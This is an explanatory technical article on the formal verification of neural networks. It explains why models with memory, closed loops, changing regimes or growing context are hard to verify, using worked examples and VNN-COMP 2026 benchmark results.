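# Why neural networks with memory or changing regimes are hard to verify formally

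## What does a neural-network verifier prove, and what changes when the model has memory?

Neural-network verification uses formal methods, or mathematical proofs about how programs behave, to check trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a set. The specification formally defines those inputs and the acceptable outputs or behaviours. A proof covers the whole set, which is usually infinite, whereas testing checks a finite sample and can miss an input that fails. Demand for verification comes mainly from safety-critical applications such as robotics and autonomous driving, where good average performance does not rule out failure in a particular case.

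Most existing verifiers address feed-forward networks, whose output depends only on the current input. Many systems in use depend on what happened earlier or operate under changing rules, which makes proofs about them much harder to obtain. For example, a speech recogniser uses earlier sounds to interpret the current one, the right steering command for a car depends on where earlier commands have taken it, and an aircraft follows different rules on the runway and in cruise.

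### The standard query

The standard verification problem is to determine whether a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs, written f(X) ⊆ Y. The best-known example is local robustness, which means that small changes to one input do not change the network's decision. For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a chosen photograph by at most ε, and Y every output in which the original class still has the highest score.

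Verifiers usually check a property by searching for a counterexample. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) writes the query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input, N is the network and Q is the negation of the property the output should satisfy. A solver searches for an input x₀ such that P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)) both hold. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x₀ is a counterexample that an engineer can run through the network.

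The annual competition for these tools follows the same convention. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition on its input, a postcondition on its output and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Because of the timeout, a tool can finish with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Robustness is only one use of the query. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also formalise fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features receive the same decision) and equivalence (a small network picks the same class as the large one it is meant to replace). Both properties compare two evaluations, so the verifier puts two networks side by side and treats the pair as one. Neither property involves time. Each evaluation starts afresh, so the order of the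 inputs makes no difference.

### Exact search and bound propagation

A layer of a network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a non-linear function to each result. The weighted sums are easy to reason about, but the non-linear function is hard. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Bollig turns each ReLU with input z and output y into a formula with two cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0 (the neuron is off), or z > 0 and y = z (the neuron is on).

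If every neuron is fixed as either on or off, the network becomes a linear function. The query is then a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. An exact verifier can therefore check the on/off patterns one by one, but a network with n neurons may have 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

A fast method for all verification queries is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-complete even for simple specifications. Bollig presents the proof, which encodes 3SAT in a network. 3SAT is the task of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up one such term per clause and uses a few extra neurons to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The sum can then reach the number of clauses only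 if some assignment satisfies them all, so a fast method for every verification query would also solve 3SAT quickly, which few computer scientists expect to be possible.

Verifiers therefore try to avoid the full search. The cheapest way is to compute a guaranteed lower and upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer, a technique known as bound propagation. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Consider the tiny network

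y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x in [0, 2].

The first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes the lower bound as 0 − 1 = −1 and the upper bound as 2 − 0 = 2, which gives the range [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it bounds each term separately, without requiring x to be the same in both. The result −1, for example, would need x = 0 in the first term and x = 2 in the second.

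A better method keeps x in the calculation by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, since it is always on or always off. For a neuron whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual pair of lines. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier then works backwards from the output, as *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes, replacing each layer with its linear bounds in terms of the previous layer until only the input x remains.

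In the example, ReLU(x) is just x, because x is never negative. The input of the second neuron, x − 1, runs from −1 to 1, so its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x − 1). Substituting the upper line gives y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0. Substituting the lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1), whose largest value on [0, 2] is 2 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = ½ and 1 for α = 1. Choosing α = 1 therefore recovers the exact range. Current verifiers search for good slopes with gradient methods, but in a network of realistic size no choice of slopes makes every bound exact.

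A verifier can tighten loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. For example, it can treat "x − 1 is negative" and "x − 1 is positive" separately. Then y = x in the first case and y = 1 in the second, and both are exact. Branch-and-bound repeats this step. It tries bounds that are quick to compute, splits a problem in two where they are too loose, and tries again on each half. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the property holds once the bounds certify every subproblem, and it fails once any subproblem yields a counterexample. The search tree can grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes, so much of the research concerns which neuron to split first.

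A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. A complete verifier can also settle every question given enough time, but it may need more time than is available, in which case it proves nothing. Interval arithmetic is sound because [−1, 2] contains every value that y can take. It is not complete, because it cannot prove that y ≥ −0.5, although the statement is true. It fails because it over-approximates, which means it uses a simpler set that contains every reachable value and possibly some that never occur. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) summarizes the trade-off: exact encodings are sound and complete but cannot handle large networks, linear approximations are sound and fast but raise false alarms, and branch-and-bound combines the two.

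Many soundness guarantees cover a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network in service rounds at every step. Some exact methods also rely on general-purpose solvers whose heuristics may break soundness, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). The 2026 competition needed a rule for such numerical differences, so Ladner and colleagues ran each reported counterexample through one fixed software version and put those that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ into a separate class. They acknowledge that numerical details may still change how borderline cases are classified. These caveats apply to feed-forward networks as well as networks with memory.

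### A network with memory

A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers from one time step to the next. This vector is its hidden state, the only route by which past inputs affect the present output. In the notation of Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the simplest version consists of two equations:

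h(t) = σ(Wₓ x(t) + Wₕ h(t−1) + bₕ)

y(t) = Wᵧ h(t) + bᵧ

The first updates the hidden state from the new input x(t) and the previous state h(t−1). The second computes the output from the new state. The matrices W and the vectors b are fixed after training, σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, and the starting state h(0) is part of the model. Widely used variants such as the LSTM and the GRU follow the same scheme but add "gates" to the update that control how much information the network keeps.

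A one-neuron example shows the consequence. Let

h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t) − 0.5), with h(0) = 0,

and let the system raise an alarm whenever h exceeds 1. The neuron accumulates whatever the readings have in excess of 0.5. Feed it a constant reading of 0.8 and h takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The input is the same at every step, but the alarm sounds only at step 4. "Does an input of 0.8 raise the alarm?" has no answer. Order matters too. The readings 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 never push h above 0.5, while the same six numbers in the order 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 set off the alarm at the third step.

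One fix is to treat the previous hidden state as a second input. The update is then an ordinary feed-forward function of two numbers, which a standard verifier can handle. For a reading of 0.8, the alarm sounds exactly when h(t−1) exceeds 0.7, so the result depends on which values of h(t−1) the input set contains. The system passes if the set stops at 0.7 but fails if it extends to 1. If the set includes every non-negative number, the verifier may return h(t−1) = 50 as a counterexample, even though the system might never reach that state.

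Marzari and Marchesini therefore restate the query for agents that act on memory, asking whether any feasible hidden state, combined with the current observation, leads to an undesired action. A hidden state is feasible if some history the agent can actually encounter would produce it. The query is precise, but it requires a description of the feasible states, which training does not provide.

The other repair is to fix the starting state and a horizon, the number of time steps the proof covers. Jacoby and colleagues add the horizon to their query as a fourth component, next to P, N and Q. Much of the work on recurrent networks has this form. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, for example, Lin and Hong (2026) take a clean sequence of m inputs, let each one vary within a radius ε, and ask whether the final classification stays the same.

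In the alarm example, suppose readings lie between 0 and 0.7. The hidden state h then grows by at most 0.2 per step. After five steps it can reach 1.0, which is not above the threshold, and after six it can reach 1.2. "No alarm" therefore holds for a horizon of five steps but not six, so a proof for five steps doesn't rule out an alarm at the sixth. If readings never exceed 0.5, h stays at 0 forever, but checking one horizon after another would never prove it. Bollig describes a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states, and proves that even some very basic questions are undecidable for runs of unrestricted length.

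### Forms of time dependence

A hidden state is one of several ways a model can depend on time. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) separates static networks from time-dependent ones and divides the latter into recurrent networks, networks that control something, and hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. A finer division helps show what a standard verifier can still do.

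| Form | What matters besides the current input | Reduction to the standard query |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The last few inputs | Exact: the window is one longer input |
| Hidden state | A stored vector | Exact for a fixed horizon |
| Growing context | All earlier inputs | One query for each sequence length |
| Closed loop | The state of the environment | For a fixed horizon, with a model of the environment |
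| Continuous time | Motion between the network's decisions | Only after discretising or enclosing that motion |
| Regime switches | The current mode of operation | For a fixed horizon and a known switching rule, case by case |
| Updated weights | What the network has learned since the proof | Only for a frozen copy |

Memory is easier to verify when it covers a fixed window. If the alarm adds up the excess over 0.5 across only the last four readings, it is a feed-forward function of four numbers. With readings of at most 0.7, the total cannot exceed 0.8, so a single query proves that this alarm stays silent in runs of any length. The accumulator, which has no limit on how far back it reaches, sounds at step 6 on the same inputs.

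Unrolling turns a network with a hidden state into a feed-forward network that reads the whole sequence at once. It copies the network once per time step and connects each copy's hidden state to the next copy. The same construction applies to state-space models such as Mamba, which update their hidden state by a linear rule, although in Mamba the rule depends on the input. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep the earlier inputs instead of compressing them into a fixed-size vector. At any given length, a transformer is a feed-forward computation that uses products and exponentials as well as weighted sums, but a proof for 100 words does not extend to 101.

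A closed loop consists of a network together with the environment it acts on, whose response becomes the network's next input. The network itself may have no memory at all, since the environment does the remembering. Akinwande and colleagues write one step as

x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B u(x(t)) + ε) δ,

where x is the state of the system, u the network's command, F the system's own dynamics, B a matrix that translates commands into motion, ε a disturbance and δ the length of the step. Their specification has two parts: every run must reach a goal set within the horizon, and no run may enter an unsafe set. Neither part is a property of u alone, so a verifier that examines the controller in isolation cannot establish them. Over a fixed horizon the loop does unroll into one large graph. If F is non-linear, the method encloses it between simpler bounding surfaces, which adds over-approximation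 on top of that from the network.

That equation advances in discrete steps, whereas a physical vehicle keeps moving between commands. No finite number of copies reproduces continuous motion exactly. A verifier must either limit its proof to a discrete model or compute a set that encloses every position the vehicle passes through.

A regime is a mode of operation with its own dynamics, network or requirements. If the alarm has a threshold of 1 by day and 0.5 by night, the same readings can produce a hidden state of 0.6 that triggers the alarm at night but not by day. When an explicit rule governs the switch between regimes, the verifier can treat the regime as another variable and split on it much as it splits on a neuron, but often nobody has written such a rule down.

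Networks whose weights change during use fit the standard query worst. The query takes f as fixed, and an update replaces f with another function that the old proof doesn't cover. A verifier could in principle treat the weights as unknowns within a range, but then unknown weights multiply unknown activations, and the layers are no longer linear even with every neuron's case fixed.

Three obstacles recur whatever form the memory takes. First, the verifier needs a description of the states that can occur, whether these are hidden vectors, environments or regimes. Second, the specification must cover behaviour over time, with conditions such as "if the reading crosses the threshold, it falls back soon afterwards", which a fixed set of allowed outputs does not express. Third, verification becomes harder with each additional step, because an exact search has more neurons to cover and a fast approximate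 proof carries the error from one step into the next.

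## Which time-dependent models do current verification tools accept?

Several leading verifiers accept recurrent networks, according to their developers, but no published benchmark description in VNN-COMP, the field's main annual competition, includes one. The competition's time-dependent benchmarks avoid memory by either giving the network a fixed window of past measurements or checking only a single step of a closed loop.

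### What the competition tests

Each entrant receives a network in ONNX, a file format that stores it as a graph of operations, and a specification in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and whoever proposes it also sets the time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, a penalty that discourages guessing. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Tools earn no points for handling an architecture that no benchmark contains.

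In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 individual problems. They list the layer types for 25 of the 30, including fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and small vision transformers, but no recurrent layers. Another benchmark consists of convolutional image classifiers. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of the other four: two variants of ACAS Xu (a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks), an adaptive cruise control and a multimodal model called smart-turn.

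Recurrent benchmarks are most likely absent because nobody proposed one. The selection process did not exclude them, since participants vote on the proposals and in 2026 every proposal received at least the one vote it needed to count. The file format, ONNX, also has operators for recurrent layers. Proposers tend to submit what the tools can already handle. One team, for example, replaced a tree of database-index networks with a single larger network because a switch between networks was inconvenient or impossible to verify.

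### How time enters without memory

Four of the 2026 benchmarks show what happens to time-dependent systems on their way into the competition.

| Benchmark | How time enters | Parameters | Inputs | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | A window of sensor readings | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Seven tools solved all 62 problems |
| cersyve | One step of a controlled system | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Three tools solved all 12 |
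| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a controlled quadrotor | 275 | 6 | Two tools solved all 80; no other tool proved any |
| LinearizeNN | A steering controller compared with a linear model | 203,000 | 4 | Nine tools solved all 60 |

The Collins benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life (RUL) of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from sensor measurements at several consecutive time steps. The robustness specifications change between 2 and 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs by 5% to 40% and require the estimate to stay stable. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to fall within an expected range for given ranges of inputs. Seven tools solved every problem, which shows that current tools can handle a fixed window of time steps, although varying so few inputs makes the robustness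 problems easier.

Such a proof applies at any moment in the component's life, like the proof for the four-reading alarm in the previous section, but it does not relate one estimate to the next. An engineer might want to know that the estimate never rises from one flight to the next without a repair, but that property involves two overlapping windows and therefore two evaluations of the network.

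The cersyve benchmark handles closed loops by combining a controller, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate (a network that marks certain states as safe) into one network, stored as an ONNX file. The verifier then checks, over the whole bounded state space, that every state marked as safe respects the constraints and that no step leads out of the marked set. Checking one step is enough because the certificate already describes the states that can occur. Finding a suitable certificate is the difficult part, and it happens before the competition starts.

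LSNC-ReLU has a similar structure. It involves a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the system moves, so that the system eventually settles. To remove the trigonometric functions, it replaces the equations of a two-dimensional quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proof then holds for the network, and extending it to the real quadrotor would require a separate bound on the difference between the two.

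### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The networks in the 2026 list range from 100 to 138 million parameters, and the results do not suggest that a recurrent network of moderate size would be easy to verify. PyRAT, the verifier that came third, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On LSNC-ReLU, which has 275 parameters, it proved none of the 68 properties that the two best tools proved.

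The difference lies in what each query covers. A VGGNet16 query covers small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, so many neurons probably stay either on or off across the whole input set. An LSNC-ReLU query covers a whole ring of states around the point where the quadrotor should settle. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns random 3SAT formulas into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does, so even its small networks can be hard to search.

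The parameter count is even less informative for recurrent networks, because unrolling copies neurons without adding parameters. A network with 128 hidden neurons has the same weights whether it runs for one step or a thousand, but over a thousand steps an exact verifier has to account for 128,000 neurons, each of which may be on or off.

### Accepting an architecture and proving something about it

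α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Its developers list recurrent networks and transformers among the architectures it supports, as do PyRAT's. NNV is a toolbox from Vanderbilt University whose developers list recurrent networks, neural controllers in closed loop and neural ordinary differential equations, which model change in continuous time. All three teams already listed recurrent networks in the 2025 report. Bright, by contrast, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Agate could not process operations whose output size depends on the input, which is an obstacle for some models that read sequences of varying length.

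The teams write these descriptions themselves, and the competition results do not test their claims about recurrent networks. To accept a type of layer, a tool needs a rule that turns bounds on the layer's inputs into sound bounds on its outputs. Even sound bounds may be too loose for the tool to prove a property.

The competition's transformer benchmark gives an idea of how large the gap can be between accepting an architecture and proving properties of it. The benchmark's proposers cut their vision transformers down to two or three layers with three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation with another standard component. They asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range could alter the classification. Out of 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 123, PyRAT 70 and n2v, a newer tool from the Vanderbilt group, only 20, although all three accept the architecture.

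ACT, which ranked tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, but some of those proofs could be wrong. The proposers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. The scoring rules penalise a false proof only when a tool produces a counterexample.

The competition has no comparable figures for recurrent networks. If a developer says a tool supports a model, the tool should be able to process it, but users still don't know how many time steps the tool can cover or how much the inputs may vary before the bounds become too loose.

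### What the specification language can express

Even a tool that handles recurrent networks well needs a query that describes the network's run over several time steps. Such queries were awkward to write in the first version of VNN-LIB, which assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the usual workaround was to merge several networks, or several copies of one network, into a single ONNX file before verification. The verifier then could not reuse results from one copy for the others, and the file it checked was not the one engineers deployed.

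Constraints that join inputs and outputs, such as "the output is at most twice the input", were also a problem. The sources disagree on whether the language itself could express them. Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 keeps the arithmetic operations of version 1.0. Since version 1.0 had no formal syntax, each tool accepted its own variant, so in practice users could not rely on joint constraints.

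Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and lets a query declare several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs. A declaration can also state that one network is equal to another, so that the verifier can transfer bounds between them. Roy and colleagues expect large efficiency gains from this. The gain is probably smaller when the copies represent successive time steps, because each copy receives a different range of hidden states, and bounds computed for one range hold for another only if the first range contains the second.

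The examples that Roy and colleagues give for repeated use of a network are monotonicity and global robustness, but the same construct can describe a run of fixed length. Take the alarm from the previous section, which sounds when its hidden state exceeds 1. Let copy t of the update have the inputs xₜ (the reading) and hₜ (the old state) and the output h′ₜ (the new state). A query about six steps declares six equal networks and asserts:

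- h₁ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = h′ₜ for t = 1 to 5
- 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 0.7 for t = 1 to 6
- h′₁ > 1 or h′₂ > 1 or … or h′₆ > 1

The second line passes the memory from one copy to the next, and the last line describes a failure. With exact arithmetic, this query is satisfiable, but the same query with five copies is unsatisfiable. This matches the five-step limit worked out earlier.

The language can therefore express bounded runs, but it has few features that make them easier to write. Assertions refer to individual numbers, so a hidden state of 128 numbers needs 128 equations for each link between steps. Every declared input has a fixed shape, so a property of sequences of any length up to 50 needs several declarations or queries. The only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so dynamics that involve a sine have to go into an ONNX file. One team of benchmark proposers did this for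 the equations of a power grid.

VNN-LIB also has no operators for time. For example, the requirement that a state above the threshold must fall back within five steps takes one line in linear temporal logic. For a run of 100 steps, a VNN-LIB query must list 95 possible failures, one for each step at which the state could exceed the threshold and then stay above it for the next five. A script can generate the list, but no finite list covers an endless run. A single-step query can still support a proof for endless runs if the user supplies a set of states that no step can leave, as in cersyve. The user cannot ask the verifier to find that set in VNN-LIB, because a query can only test whether some input satisfies the assertions.

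The new version is coming into use. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not recognise something. Four benchmarks in the extended track, which takes proposals with less support from participants, existed only in version 2.0. For each of those four, between two and five of the 13 tools solved at least one problem.

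### The taxiing controller

VNN-COMP has no queries about a full closed-loop run over time. A separate event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural-network control systems, in which tools must enclose both the network's output and the physical system's motion. The two kinds of problem depend on each other, as one aircraft controller shows.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) wanted to prove that an aircraft stays on the runway when a neural network steers it along a taxiway using pictures from a camera on the wing. Since nobody can write down the set of all pictures the camera might take, they followed earlier work and replaced the camera with a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The controller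 and the picture generator together form a feed-forward network with four inputs, and the system's memory is in the aircraft's position.

Earlier analyses assumed that the controller acts once per second. A faster controller usually steers better, but it takes more steps in the same period, and over-approximation error accumulates with each step. Using a fixed-frequency method, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could guarantee safety for 90% of the state space at one action per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred.

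They then treated the controller as acting continuously. Their method divides the state space into 16,384 cells and replaces the network in each cell with a linear model plus a margin for error. The reachability tool CORA computes which cells the aircraft can enter next, and a search through the resulting graph finds the starting cells from which the aircraft cannot leave the runway. This raised the guaranteed share to 84%.

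The guarantee holds only if the network's command really stays within the margin around the linear model. That is a standard verification query for each cell, with a joint constraint on input x and output f(x):

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where A and b define the linear model and l and u the margin. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues gave these queries to α,β-CROWN and nnenum, another verifier. For about 80% of the cells the tools produced neither a proof nor a counterexample. Most queries to α,β-CROWN still timed out with a limit of 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors. In a few of the remaining cells the tools found outputs about 5% beyond the permitted range. After widening the margins by 10%, the researchers still obtained a safe share of 83%, but that figure rests on linear models that the tools had largely been unable to confirm.

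ArjomandBigdeli and Bak turned such queries into the LinearizeNN benchmark. They added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output, followed by a linear layer, so the specification only has to constrain outputs. In 2026, nine tools, including both from the 2024 experiment, solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The time limits averaged 15 minutes per problem. Another of the nine, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound, but the remaining eight do not depend on it.

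The cause of this marked improvement is uncertain. In 2024 ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspected that the joint constraints caused the earlier difficulty, but they had already added the extra connection for α,β-CROWN, and most of its queries still timed out. Better tools, an easier selection of cells or both may explain the later success. The benchmark's description omits how its 60 problems relate to the 16,384 original cells, so we can't conclude that the tools could now confirm the whole taxiing analysis. Even if they could, the guarantee would cover only images from the generator, and a real camera may produce others.

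## What is the state of a network when nobody has written it down?

The taxiing controller's only memory was the aircraft's position and heading, which engineers can measure in metres and degrees. A recurrent network learns during training to store its memory in a vector of numbers, and nobody has recorded what the numbers mean or which combinations can occur.

### What a model checker receives

Model checkers are programs that explore every possible run of a system described as a state machine. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) defines one such machine, the deterministic finite automaton, and a recurrent network that accepts or rejects sequences, each with four parts. The automaton's parts are a finite set of states Q, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, a starting state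 q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The network's parts are the number k of entries in its hidden state, an update function f, a starting vector h₀, and a function g that labels each vector as accepting or rejecting.

The network therefore has a starting state and a rule for moving to the next state, but its possible states are all vectors of k real numbers instead of the finite list Q.

Suppose a lift door can be closed, opening, open or closing. A model checker starts at "closed", follows every transition, marks each state it visits and stops when it finds no new ones. By then it has covered every state the door can reach, however long it runs. On a recurrent network, the same search may produce a new vector at every step and never end. Because the door's states have names, an engineer can also require that the lift never moves while the door is open. To write a similar rule about the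 57th entry of a hidden vector, the engineer would first have to find out what that entry represents.

### Too many states or too few

A verifier needs the set of feasible hidden states, meaning those that some possible history produces. Consider a network with two hidden numbers, p and q, that both start at 0.5. For each reading x between 0 and 1, it computes

p(t) = (p(t−1) + x(t)) / 2

q(t) = (q(t−1) + 1 − x(t)) / 2

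p and q always add up to 1, because adding the equations gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Suppose a vehicle accelerates when p exceeds 0.6 and brakes when q exceeds 0.6. It can never do both at once, since p and q would then add up to more than 1.

A verifier that bounds p and q separately cannot prove this. Each number lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier works with a square that contains the point (1, 1), where the vehicle would accelerate and brake together, even though no history leads to that point. Computing further steps doesn't help, because interval arithmetic maps the square to itself. Adding the equation p + q = 1 would solve the problem, but in a trained network with 128 hidden numbers, the feasible states may lie on a curved surface whose equation nobody knows.

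Another option is to run the network on recorded data and check only the vectors that appear. If the recorded readings alternate between 1 and 0, p takes the values 0.75, 0.375, 0.6875, 0.34375 and so on. Every recorded vector has p below 0.8, but two readings of 1 at the start would push p to 0.875. Checking sampled states proves nothing about the states the samples leave out, which may include the ones that violate the property.

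The set must contain every feasible state for the proof to be sound, and should contain few others for it to be useful. Marzari and Marchesini measured how much the extra states can distort a result. They trained agents with a hidden state of four numbers to cross a 4×4 grid. The agents chose a move that led to a collision in 23.87% of hidden states drawn uniformly from the whole range, compared with 1.44% of feasible states.

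They could determine the feasible states exactly only because the grid was so small. In general, measuring the share of feasible states that cause a violation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula. Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate this share by sampling.

### Matching the memory to the environment

Agents often need memory because they cannot observe everything at once, which is called partial observation. For example, a sign at the start of a corridor might show a robot which way to turn at the far end. When the robot gets there, it can no longer see the sign, and the wrong branch has a hole in the floor.

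At the junction, the robot's hidden state encodes either "left" or "right", and the safe branch is either left or right. If the robot remembers correctly, only two of the four combinations can occur. A verifier that computes the possible memories and the possible environments separately, and then combines them, also includes the two impossible combinations, in which the robot falls into the hole.

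This is the same error as the point (1, 1), except that one of the two quantities now lies outside the network. To correct it, the verifier needs the feasible pairs of hidden state and environment state. A perfect list of feasible hidden states would not be enough, since "left" and "right" are both feasible. Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state and an environment state can occur together, using pairs recorded while the agent explores during training. Recording these pairs requires access to the full state of the environment, which a simulator provides but a real corridor may not.

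### Hidden state and context

A transformer's memory is easier to read because it consists of the inputs received so far, called the context. Implementations also store intermediate vectors to save time, but a verifier can recompute these from the context. In a language model, each item in the context is a token (a word or part of a word) from a known vocabulary, so a specification can refer directly to earlier text. If a user supplies the whole text, the context can be any sequence of tokens up to the maximum length.

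A transformer is difficult to verify because its context grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. A recurrent network's hidden state has the same number of entries after ten tokens as after ten thousand. If two histories lead to the same vector, the network treats them identically from then on, so one proof about that vector covers both. A transformer keeps the two histories separate. State-space models such as Mamba also have a fixed-size hidden state, so they share the recurrent network's problem of describing which vectors can occur.

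Transformers also have that problem when the model writes part of its own context, as in a conversation. Many token sequences contain replies that the model would never have given, so a verifier that includes those sequences can report violations that cannot happen.

### Grouping hidden vectors into states

If a trained network's hidden vectors form groups whose members behave alike, each group could serve as a state in a readable automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues first proposed this in 1991. Casey gave the idea some theoretical support in 1996 by proving that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that automaton.

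*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a procedure that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The procedure divides the range of each hidden number into equal intervals, dividing the space of vectors into a grid of cells. From the starting vector, it tries every input symbol, records which cell each new vector falls into, and continues until it finds no new cells. It uses a single vector in each cell to determine the transitions for the whole cell.

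That last step can produce a wrong automaton. The alarm from the first section adds the reading minus 0.5 to its hidden state, never lets the state fall below 0, and sounds when the state exceeds 1. Suppose the readings are always 0.2 or 0.8 and the state is divided into three cells, 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, and above 1. From 0, a reading of 0.2 leaves the state at 0 and a reading of 0.8 moves it to 0.3, so both keep it in the lowest cell. The search then stops with a one-state automaton that never sounds the alarm, although the real alarm sounds after four readings of 0.8 in a row.

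A sound version would record every cell that any vector in the current cell can reach. With a reading of 0.8, the lowest cell can then lead to the middle one (0.5 becomes 0.8), and the middle cell to the top one (0.9 becomes 1.2). This automaton includes every run of the network, so a proof that it never reaches some state also holds for the network. But it also includes a run that raises an alarm after two readings, which the network cannot do. Smaller cells would reduce the number of such impossible runs, but the verifier has to bound the update over each whole cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially as hidden numbers are added.

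Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden numbers. Weiss and colleagues applied the method to networks with at least 50, where dividing each number's range into only two intervals gave at least 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. The method could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

Clustering methods such as k-means avoid the grid by grouping the vectors that appear in sample runs, but the user must choose the number of clusters. Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The resulting automata only approximated the rule, to a nesting depth of three, and accepted some unbalanced sequences.

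### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a sequence belongs to the language, which can be done by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it fails. Equivalence queries are probably intractable to answer exactly for a recurrent network.

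As a substitute, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough automaton built by grouping hidden vectors. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the procedure splits one of its groups and starts the comparison again. The rough automaton starts with a single state. The first split is more aggressive, but each later split adds only one state, so the automaton's size doesn't depend directly on how many numbers a hidden vector contains.

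The method worked well on simple languages. For seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, it recovered the correct automaton from networks with 100 hidden units per layer in under two seconds each. For languages defined by random ten-state automata over three letters, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random sequences of length 1,000.

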